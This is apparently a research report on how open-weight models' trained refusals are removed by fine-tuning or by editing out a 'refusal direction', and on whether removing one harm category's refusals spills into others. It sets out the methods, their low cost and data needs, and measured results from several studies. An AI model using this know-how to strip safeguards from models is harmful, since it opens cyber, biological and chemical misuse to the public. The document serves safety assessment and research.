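# Removing safety guardrails from open-weight AI models, and whether removing one category leaves the others intact

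## What guardrails are and why open weights expose them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These trained refusals are one kind of guardrail, or safeguard, which is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm.

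Anyone who has a model's weights can train or edit away its refusals. It is less clear how removing refusals in one harm category (a group of harmful requests on one subject) affects refusals in the others. A model that loses its refusals about cyberattacks might still refuse requests about biological weapons, or it might lose those refusals too.

### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a large calculation that takes in text as numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The weights are the stored numbers that determine how the calculation runs. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*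 (2025). They fit in a file of about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single high-end chip. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Producing the larger model's weights took 2.1 million hours of chip time, but anyone can download them for free without repeating that work.

Developers arrive at the weights in stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out. In pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. This takes weeks or months and produces a "base model", which can continue almost any kind of text. Most of what a model knows comes from this stage, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out, and once the knowledge is in the weights it is hard to get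 out again. ("Knows" here means only that the weights let the model produce correct answers on a subject.)

Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good responses, or reward the responses they want and penalise the others. Refusal training is part of this stage. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for declining, until it also declines new requests of a similar kind. Even the best-guarded products answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

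Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge intact. A model that declines to explain how a piece of malicious software works may still know everything it needs to explain it. An attacker therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything dangerous. Proud and Fram (2026) write in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that an attacker can strip the refusals with little effort because the underlying capabilities stay in the parameters.

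### What publication changes

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* contrasts closed models with open-weight ones. People can use a closed model only through its developer's app or programming interface, and the weights stay on servers the developer controls. The developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on.

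A developer who releases a model's weights can no longer see how people use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this first among the misuse risks of open release. The admission is more credible because Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models itself. Without seeing how the model is used, the developer cannot spot a pattern of abuse, trace an incident to its source, or learn that someone has removed the safeguards.

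The developer also loses the power to withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Websites that host model files can delete them, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved.

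Anyone may modify an open-weight model. OpenAI acknowledges in its gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

The same freedom is the reason for publishing weights. Researchers can study a model from the inside, hospitals can keep patient records on their own machines, and developers can adapt a model to languages that no large company serves. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk from those models among well-resourced actors. Still, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the capability.

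### Where protection can sit

In addition to refusals, a developer can put system-level safeguards around the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, checks on who holds an account, and staff who watch for abuse. The developer can also try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material, chiefly by data filtering, which means leaving that material out of the training data.

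A download contains only the weights, while the filters and account checks stay on the developer's servers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore rules out both as defences for open-weight models. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, still sees some use in publishing one, because it protects against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and gives honest companies something to build into their products.

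Refusals are part of a model's weights, so they remain in a downloaded copy unless someone removes them. A person who runs the model unchanged will get much the same refusals as everyone else.

Gaps in a model's knowledge also remain when its weights are released. They are harder to undo than refusals, because removing the refusals can't reveal what the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues call careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. However, a user can still train the missing material back in, at some expense, or paste it into the prompt. The explainer *The Open-Weight Problem* stresses that a model that never learned a dangerous fact can still reason with it once somebody supplies it in the prompt.

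OpenAI gave gpt-oss both of the protections that remain in a model after it is downloaded. It filtered harmful content out of the pre-training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and then trained the model to refuse a wide range of requests. It told companies building on the models that they might need to add system-level protections themselves. Because a refusal can follow from either data filtering or refusal training, two models may refuse the same question about a pathogen in ways that look identical, even though only one of them contains the answer.

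### Two ways of changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. As in the original training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the output the trainer wants and shifts the weights slightly towards it. Developers use this process to instil refusals, and other people can use it to remove them. They need far less data and computation than the developer needed to train the model, because it already has the knowledge. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, so a malicious user might both remove a model's refusals and specialise it for a harmful task. Tse and colleagues warn that even training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken refusals, so a firm adapting a model for customer service might make it less guarded without noticing.

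Weight editing changes a model's parameters by calculation, without training. When people use it to suppress refusals, they call it abliteration. It relies on the refusal direction, a pattern in the internal activity of many models that separates the requests they refuse from the requests they answer. The editor estimates this pattern and alters the weights so that they can no longer produce it. Without that signal, the model answers requests it would have refused. The edit teaches the model nothing new, so these answers draw on what was already in the weights.

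Both methods make a lasting change to the model's weights. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that tricks a model into answering, for example by phrasing a request as a poem. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user meets the same refusals. Someone who modifies the weights can upload the new model, and people who don't know how to remove refusals can then use a model without them.

### Measuring what a removal did

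The simplest measure of a model's guardrails is the refusal rate, the share of a set of harmful requests that the model declines. Testers give the model the requests, and a human or another model judges each reply. If the rate falls from 95% to 5% after a modification, the model no longer refuses most of the requests in that set.

That figure doesn't measure whether the answers are any good. A crude modification can damage a model so that it agrees to everything but writes rambling or wrong text. Testers therefore also look at the quality of the answers, often by checking whether the model still handles ordinary requests well. Capability, meaning how much the model knows and can do in the dangerous field, needs a separate measure, because a model can refuse questions it knows the answers to. Proud and Fram trained models to refuse questions about geography, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous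 subject. The models declined all 159 direct test questions, but when asked to say yes or no to a list of candidate answers, they picked the right one about nine times in ten if the list contained it.

Dombrowski and colleagues measure compliance, capability and answer quality separately. For capability they use multiple-choice questions that are not themselves harmful, and they read off the probability that the model assigns to each option, so that a model inclined to refuse still yields a score. Multiplying compliance by capability gives what they call effective dangerous capability. If compliance is simply the share of requests that the model does not refuse, then

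usable dangerous capability = (1 − refusal rate) × capability.

The safety gap is the difference in this quantity between the model without its safeguards and the same model with them. The invented figures below illustrate this, with capability scored from 0 (pure guessing) to 100 (expert).

| Invented model | Refusal rate, before → after removal | Capability | Usable before | Usable after | Safety gap |
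|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 5% → 0% | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Middling | 90% → 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 | 24 |
| Strong | 90% → 10% | 80 | 8 | 72 | 64 |
| Strong, damaged by the removal | 90% → 10% | 80 → 40 | 8 | 36 | 28 |

The ignorant model refuses almost nothing, but its low refusal rate means little because it is capable of so little. An attacker gets less from it than from the strong model with its safeguards on (1.9 against 8). The middling and strong models have identical refusal rates throughout, yet the same fall of 80 percentage points opens a gap of 24 in the middling model and 64 in the strong one. As long as the removal does not harm the model, the gap is the fall in the refusal rate times the capability, so any given fall matters more in a stronger model. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in real models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the gap widened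 as the models grew. In the last row, the removal halves the model's capability and so halves what the attacker gets, which is why answer quality matters as well as the refusal rate.

The product is a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would give the model realistic, high-risk requests and compare its replies with experts' answers, but they know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Raw multiple-choice scores also overstate capability, because a model that knows nothing would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The invented scale avoids this by starting at the score expected from guessing.

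### What "intact" can mean

Some people have good reasons to want a model with only some of its refusals removed. Security teams, for example, study attacks to stop them, so a model that refuses every question about malicious code is of limited use to them. They don't need a model that helps with pathogens. Selective removal is the attempt to remove refusals in one harm category and keep the rest. Its typical failure is spillover, in which the model also loses refusals in categories that the removal did not target.

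Suppose someone removes a model's refusals about cyberattacks and reports that its other safeguards stayed intact. This could mean that the edit did not affect the other safeguards, or that they would withstand a deliberate attempt to remove them. The two claims need different evidence.

Let R(θ) be the rate at which a model with weights θ refuses requests about biological weapons, and let e be the edit that targets cyberattack refusals. The edit left the biological weapons safeguard intact if R(e(θ)) is about equal to R(θ), which a tester can establish by running the same requests before and after the edit. The safeguard can withstand attack if R(a(θ)) stays high for every modification a within some budget B, including modifications that target biological weapons refusals. To support this second claim, a tester has to attack the safeguard competently and in more than one way.

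The definition has to include the attacker's resources, because no safeguard withstands everything. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and Proud and Fram add that an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch. The useful measure is therefore tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes someone with the weights to undo a safeguard.

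If a low-effort edit aimed at refusals about cyberattacks also removes those about biological weapons, then the refusals about biological weapons can't withstand even a low-effort attack that wasn't aimed at them. But their survival wouldn't show that they can withstand a deliberate attack, since they may have survived only because nobody was targeting them. Even refusals that withstand one deliberate attack may fail against a different one. Proud and Fram trained models to keep their refusals, again on a harmless subject, when an attacker edits out the refusal direction. The models kept roughly 89% or more of their refusals under that attack, but a short fine-tuning run reduced this to 20% or less in every model.

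The weaker claim still has some practical value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Someone who downloads a model with its cyberattack refusals already removed, and who cannot modify it further, will still encounter any refusals the edit left intact. But whoever made that model has already shown most of the skill needed to remove the next category.

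## How models represent refusal, and what theory predicts about separate categories

Whether a model can be made to stop refusing requests about cyberattacks while still refusing those about biological weapons depends partly on how it produces refusals. If one mechanism handles every subject, disabling it for cyberattacks disables it for all of them, but if each subject has its own mechanism, someone could in principle remove one and leave the rest. Researchers have studied models' internal activity to find out which is the case, and their picture has become more complicated since 2024.

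### How researchers find a refusal direction

As a model processes a request, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, each list has 3,584 entries. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

To find a refusal direction, researchers run two sets of requests through the model, harmful ones that it refuses and harmless ones that it answers. They average the activations in each set and take the difference:

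r = average(refused) − average(answered)

The arrow r runs from the activation of a typical answered request to that of a typical refused one. A new request's refusal signal is how far its activation lies along r.

The difference shows only that the two sets produce different activations, so researchers also test whether r affects refusal. They subtract the part of each activation that lies along r and check whether the model stops refusing. They also add r to the activations for harmless requests and check whether the model starts refusing. Editing the weights makes the subtraction permanent.

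The direction depends on which requests go into the two sets. If the refused requests all concern hacking and the answered ones concern cooking, the direction mixes refusal with the subject of hacking. Using the same harmless requests for two categories can also make their directions look more alike than they are, because both are measured from the same starting point. To limit such problems, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 groups of prompts on shared topics, pairing each request that a model should refuse with a nearly identical one that it should answer.

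### The single-direction account

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model, removing one direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

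The harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues used covered many subjects, so their result suggested that refusals in different harm categories use the same mechanism. It did not prove this, because an average over many subjects includes part of what is specific to each. Removing that average could weaken refusals in every category even if the categories had partly separate directions. Arditi and colleagues describe the work as more of an existence proof, and allow that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

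Some later work supports a common direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) concludes that a single direction can account for refusals of harmful requests across tasks, while mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary from task to task. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate detectors for different kinds of harm and found that, at almost every layer of the model, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation across the detectors.

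Those detectors measure whether a model recognizes harm, not whether it refuses. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that harm and refusal have separate directions, and that a jailbroken model could still recognize a request as harmful while answering it. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that suppressing harm features weakens refusal features downstream. The link also differs between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested four models and found that refusal depended on harm specifically in two, on broader moral content in one, and on something it could not identify in the last.

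A model might detect cyberattacks and pathogens separately, then pass both signals to one shared refusal stage. Removing refusal for only one subject might then be possible by editing the earlier stage, but an edit to the shared stage would affect both.

### Accounts with several directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for directions that control refusal, rather than relying on averages. They found cones with up to five dimensions, each a set of directions spreading from one point. Removing almost any direction in a cone suppresses refusals, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grows. They also found directions that barely affected one another, and removing several of these together suppressed refusals better than removing one.

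Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions that work on harmful requests in general, and tested them on a mixed set. Finding five dimensions of refusal this way doesn't show that one is for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. A model could have many refusal directions that each work on every subject.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a Llama model's activations before and after training it to refuse jailbreaks. One dominant direction governed refusal, and smaller ones tracked how people phrased a request, for instance as fiction or role-play. When the researchers removed a secondary direction associated with one jailbreak technique, the model stopped refusing that technique but still refused others. Removing the dominant direction eliminated all the refusals the model had learned from the extra training. So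 a model can lose some refusals and keep others, but in this case which ones it lost depended on the style of the request, not its subject.

Refusal seems to have both shared and separate parts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found distinct directions that overlapped moderately. Yet strengthening any of them made the models refuse almost everything, and mainly the wording of the refusals differed. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of features specific to a subject or style. Removing a direction derived from a single kind usually eliminated less than a quarter of refusals across a mixed test set, while removing one derived from all 11 eliminated 70% to 87%, depending on the model.

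Adding refusals gives a similar result. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edited a small Gemma model to refuse more requests about crime, and the model's refusal rate on them rose from 64% to 93%. It also rose from 78% to 94% for hateful content and from 55% to 85% for sexual content, though the edit targeted neither.

The clearest separation appears in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), which studied how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests and how it refuses questions about itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. Suppressing features associated with harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Suppressing features associated with questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35%, with refusals of harmful requests at 95%. However, each test used only 10 to 20 prompts, and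 in the second case the model mostly replaced formal refusals with evasions without revealing much more. The result also may not extend to categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are closer to each other than either is to a question about hidden instructions.

The single-direction account fits some newer models less well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found it harder to separate refusal from general ability by removing one direction. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found refusal information spread over many dimensions in a reasoning model with 80 billion weights. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), which is mainly about cyberattack refusals, also reports a wider spread in many modern models.

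### Why the first few words matter

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied what refusal training changes in a model's answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they compared the predictions of safety-trained models with those of their base versions, word by word, along harmful answers. The predictions differed mostly over the first few words and were much closer further into the answer.

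They call this shallow safety alignment, and it works because refusals begin in much the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful responses to 69% of the same requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training needed to teach it little more than how to begin one.

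The same shortcut makes refusals fragile. A trained model that is already partway into a harmful answer often continues it. Fine-tuning also changes the opening words of a response most, and in one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, a very short run on harmful examples raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88%. The model may still detect the harm, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness grow stronger as a harmful answer continues.

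Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, connects these repeated openings to the refusal direction. During training, each example nudges the model's activations towards the first word of the desired response. If every refusal starts with the same word, the nudges line up and refusal ends up concentrated in very few directions. A quantity called the stable rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation, expresses this. For the first words in a set of training refusals it equals

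1 ÷ (share of refusals that begin with the commonest word).

The stable rank is 1 if all the refusals begin with "I", and 4 if four openings are equally common. In the activations of the model Labunets studied, it was only about 1 to 3, and training on more varied openings raised it and made refusals harder to remove along one direction. The study covers a single model with one billion weights, and the openings did not vary by harm category. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the compatible finding that pushing a small model along its full refusal direction affected its behaviour indistinguishably from pushing it along a single feature for the opening of a refusal.

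If refusals about every subject begin alike, fine-tuning a model to begin its answers about cyberattacks helpfully could easily change how it begins its answers about pathogens. This spillover isn't inevitable, because a model processes the request before it starts to answer, so it could learn to begin differently for different subjects. Refusal training can also affect more than the start of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and found that, well into an answer, they suppressed harmful words 2.7 times as strongly as models given standard training.

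### What overlap predicts

If all harm categories share one refusal direction, removing it to stop refusals of cyberattack requests should also stop refusals in every other category. If each category has its own direction, at right angles to the others, removing one should leave the others intact. If the directions overlap, removing one should weaken the others by an amount that can be calculated.

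Suppose refusals about cyberattacks and about biological weapons each have a direction of length 1. Their cosine similarity, c, is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The biological weapons direction can be split into a part of length c along the cyberattack direction and a part at right angles to it, which has length √(1 − c²) by Pythagoras's theorem. Removing the cyberattack direction deletes the first part and leaves the second.

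The fraction left is 0.95 for c = 0.3, 0.80 for c = 0.6, and 0.44 for c = 0.9. Two directions can therefore overlap quite a lot before removing one takes away much of the other.

This may understate the damage, since the surviving piece no longer points exactly where the original did. If later layers respond only to the original biological weapons direction, the relevant measure is the surviving piece's length along that direction, which is 1 − c², or 0.91, 0.64 and 0.19. The geometry doesn't determine which measure is right for a given model.

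An editor who wanted to protect the biological weapons refusals could remove only the part of the cyberattack direction that it does not share with the biological weapons direction. This would leave the biological weapons signal intact, but also a fraction c of the cyberattack signal. The edit would remove most of the cyberattack signal at c = 0.3 but would hardly weaken the cyberattack refusals at c = 0.9. In the second case, the editor would have to accept that small effect or remove the whole cyberattack direction, which would also weaken the biological weapons refusals.

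### From a weaker signal to fewer refusals

*EmoRSS* (2026) treats refusal as a threshold effect, in which a model refuses a request when the signal along the refusal direction exceeds a certain level. In its tests, a detector built this way distinguished refusals from answers almost perfectly. Reducing the signal by a fifth therefore need not reduce refusals by a fifth. The model can still refuse a request far above the threshold after much of the signal is gone, while a small drop is enough to make it answer a request just above the threshold.

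As an invented example, suppose the refusal signals for biological weapons requests follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 6. It then refuses 98% of these requests. The table shows their refusal rate after someone removes the cyberattack direction, assuming every signal shrinks by the same factor.

| Cosine similarity c | Fraction left, √(1 − c²) | Refusal rate | Fraction left, 1 − c² | Refusal rate |
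|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 98% | 1.00 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 97% | 0.91 | 96% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 89% | 0.64 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 3% | 0.19 | 0% |

At c = 0.3, a tester would barely notice the spillover. At c = 0.9, the biological weapons refusals are gone, although 44% of the signal may remain. The middle row is harder to interpret because the same overlap leaves the model with either most of its refusals or fewer than two thirds, depending on which measure applies.

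Two categories that overlap equally with cyberattacks can lose very different amounts of refusal, because the loss also depends on how strong their signals were at first. If the signals in some other category averaged 8 instead of 10, the model would initially refuse 84% of those requests. With c = 0.6 and 0.80 of the signal left, it would refuse 60%, a loss of 24 percentage points compared with 8 for biological weapons. The threshold can also change. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image to a request shifts it in models that accept images.

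The assumption that removing one direction affects another only through their overlap also fails in real models. Wollschläger and colleagues took two refusal directions at right angles and removed one. The other grew weaker in later layers, because each layer transforms its input in ways that simple geometry doesn't capture. Spillover is thus possible even at c = 0. Removal may also weaken refusal less than the overlap predicts. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which lie dormant until earlier features are suppressed and might then keep refusals going.

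Cosine similarity also can't show whether spillover is stronger one way than the other, because it has the same value both ways. Son and colleagues compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge, and found that the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Detectors trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but detectors trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. These results are about detecting refusals, not removing them, but they are a reason to test whether removing refusals about cyberattacks affects refusals about biological weapons, and vice versa.

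### Correlation and cause

Many internal patterns differ between refused and answered requests without causing the refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) could tell different forms of prompt apart from the first layer, long before the activity most closely related to refusal appeared. It concluded that such separation cannot explain refusal by itself. More generally, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined internal features that correlation had identified as genuine, and found that up to 77% of them had no causal effect in a poor-quality analysis and 9% had none in an excellent one.

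Intervening on a direction gives better evidence, because if removing it stops the refusals, it must have contributed to them, though it may not be the only cause. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to select small sets of weights for instilling refusal. Both sets worked, although they overlapped by only 3% to 6%. When different parts of a model can produce the same behaviour, finding one is little evidence of how many others exist. Wollschläger and colleagues accept that models may contain refusal mechanisms their search missed.

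Suppose someone removes the direction a model uses to refuse cyberattack requests, and the model still refuses requests about biological weapons. Those refusals might depend on a separate direction. They might depend on the same direction, but the edit left enough of its signal to trigger them, in which case a slightly stronger edit would eliminate them. Or a backup mechanism might have started producing them after the edit. We can't tell which explanation is right from the refusal rate after one edit.

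## Experiments that remove refusals across the board

Most researchers who remove refusals from a model try to remove them in every category. They then measure how many refusals remain and how much ability the model has lost.

### The 2023 fine-tuning studies

In October 2023, three groups reported that a small amount of fine-tuning undoes refusal training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned Meta's model on a single GPU for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%). The fine-tuned version refused five, and its scores on two general tests barely changed.

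They also asked 103 questions about copyright, which the training data had not covered. Including these raised the fine-tuned model's overall refusal rate to 1.9%, which implies that it refused about 12 of the copyright questions, or roughly 12%. That is low, but well above the 0.6% in the categories the training did cover.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples each. Fine-tuning raised the share of 200 test questions that the models answered harmfully from between 0% and 25.5% to between 98% and 99.5%. The questions covered illegal activity, hate speech and malware, all categories absent from the training examples, so this is early evidence of spillover. The number of categories in the training data made little difference. Training on 100 examples from two categories gave an automated harmfulness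 score of 0.0138, compared with 0.0153 for 100 examples from ten categories. Training in English also removed most refusals in Chinese and French.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, needed even less data. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, raised its share of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. For a small Llama 2 model, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and 50 examples raised it to 80%.

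They then fine-tuned both models on popular datasets of ordinary, harmless instructions. On one of these, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Of the 11 harm categories they tested, refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, in both models and on every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suspect that the developers' safety training covered some categories less thoroughly, or that the pre-training data was unbalanced. Either could leave some categories with a weaker refusal signal, but they did not measure this.

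Removing refusals soon took even less computing time. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts it at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Its own tests took one minute for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and 30 minutes for the 70-billion version. The result can be a small add-on file that other people attach to their own copy of the model.

### The Safety Gap study

These early studies counted harmful answers but did not measure how much the model knew about the most dangerous subjects. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured both in 11 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. They removed refusals from each model by fine-tuning it on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and, separately, by editing out its refusal direction.

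To measure compliance, the researchers used a language model to help write 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An AI judge then decided whether each reply complied. To measure knowledge, they used an existing set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on the same three subjects. They multiplied the two scores to get the measure of usable dangerous capability on which the safety gap is based.

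The table shows their results for biology. The gaps follow from their published scores.

| Model | Knowledge | Compliance before | After fine-tuning | After weight editing | Gap, fine-tuning | Gap, weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
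| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.83 | 39% | 81% | 100% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 3% | 80% | no result | 0.65 | no result |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.51 | 74% | 51% | no result | −0.15 | no result |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 75% | 79% | 92% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 43% | 98% | 99% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.81 | 20% | 95% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
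| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 | 21% | 92% | 98% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The gap broadly widens with model size, as Dombrowski and colleagues concluded, but not consistently. Both 70-billion-parameter Llama models have a smaller gap than the 8-billion one because they refused less to begin with. In the Qwen family, the gap widens partly because the larger models originally refused more. The smallest Qwen model already answered 74% of the dangerous questions before fine-tuning, which made it less compliant.

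The capability that remains after refusals are removed follows a more regular pattern, rising with model size. In the fine-tuned Llama models, usable capability rises from 0.33 in the smallest to 0.68 in the largest. Knowledge of biology, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, nearly doubles between the smallest and largest Llama models, from 0.43 to 0.80.

Refusals in the three categories fell together. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered between 0% and 2% of the questions in each category, and the edited version answered 98% or 99%. After harmful fine-tuning, the categories differed most in the 3-billion-parameter model, which answered 70% of the biology questions, 63% of the chemistry questions and 50% of the cyberattack questions. After either method, no model refused more than about half of the questions in any category.

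Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 safe examples raised its compliance on biology from 0% to 74%, about as much as the harmful examples did, even though many of the safe examples were refusals of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues had found much milder effects from harmless data, but they also found that more aggressive training weakened guardrails more, which may explain some of the difference.

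The study covers only two model families. FAR.AI's own summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, adds that the study's small datasets may not show everything a model can do.

### TamperBench

A model may keep its refusals after one fine-tuning run only because the attacker chose poor settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, therefore searched for effective settings. They tested 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. For most attacks, they made 40 attempts on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

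They tried nine attacks, none of which was weight editing. Six used various forms of harmful fine-tuning, two used harmless fine-tuning, and one manipulated the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights.

Their measure of harmfulness comes from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. An AI judge decides whether each reply is a refusal and, if it isn't, rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score for a reply is

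(1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, a detailed and persuasive harmful answer scores 1, and a middling answer rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning had less effect, with an average score of 0.35 on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. A few further tests suggest that size does not protect models, since a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model reached 0.93.

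With a determined search, the study found a way past strong safeguards in every model that had them, but its 21 models did not have 21 separate sets of strong safeguards. They include base models, which have had little or no refusal training, and five variants of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model already scored 0.64 before any attack.

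When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost ability and looked only for the highest harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the general test from 59% to 18%. The judge still rated that model as very harmful, but it would probably be little use to an attacker.

Refusal training did not consistently make models less harmful after the attacks. Post-trained Qwen3 models were slightly less harmful than their base versions, but post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than theirs. Refusals don't explain the difference between the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, because both versions refused 10% of requests after the malicious attacks. The post-trained version was more harmful because it wrote better answers.

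### DeepSeek-R1 and closed models

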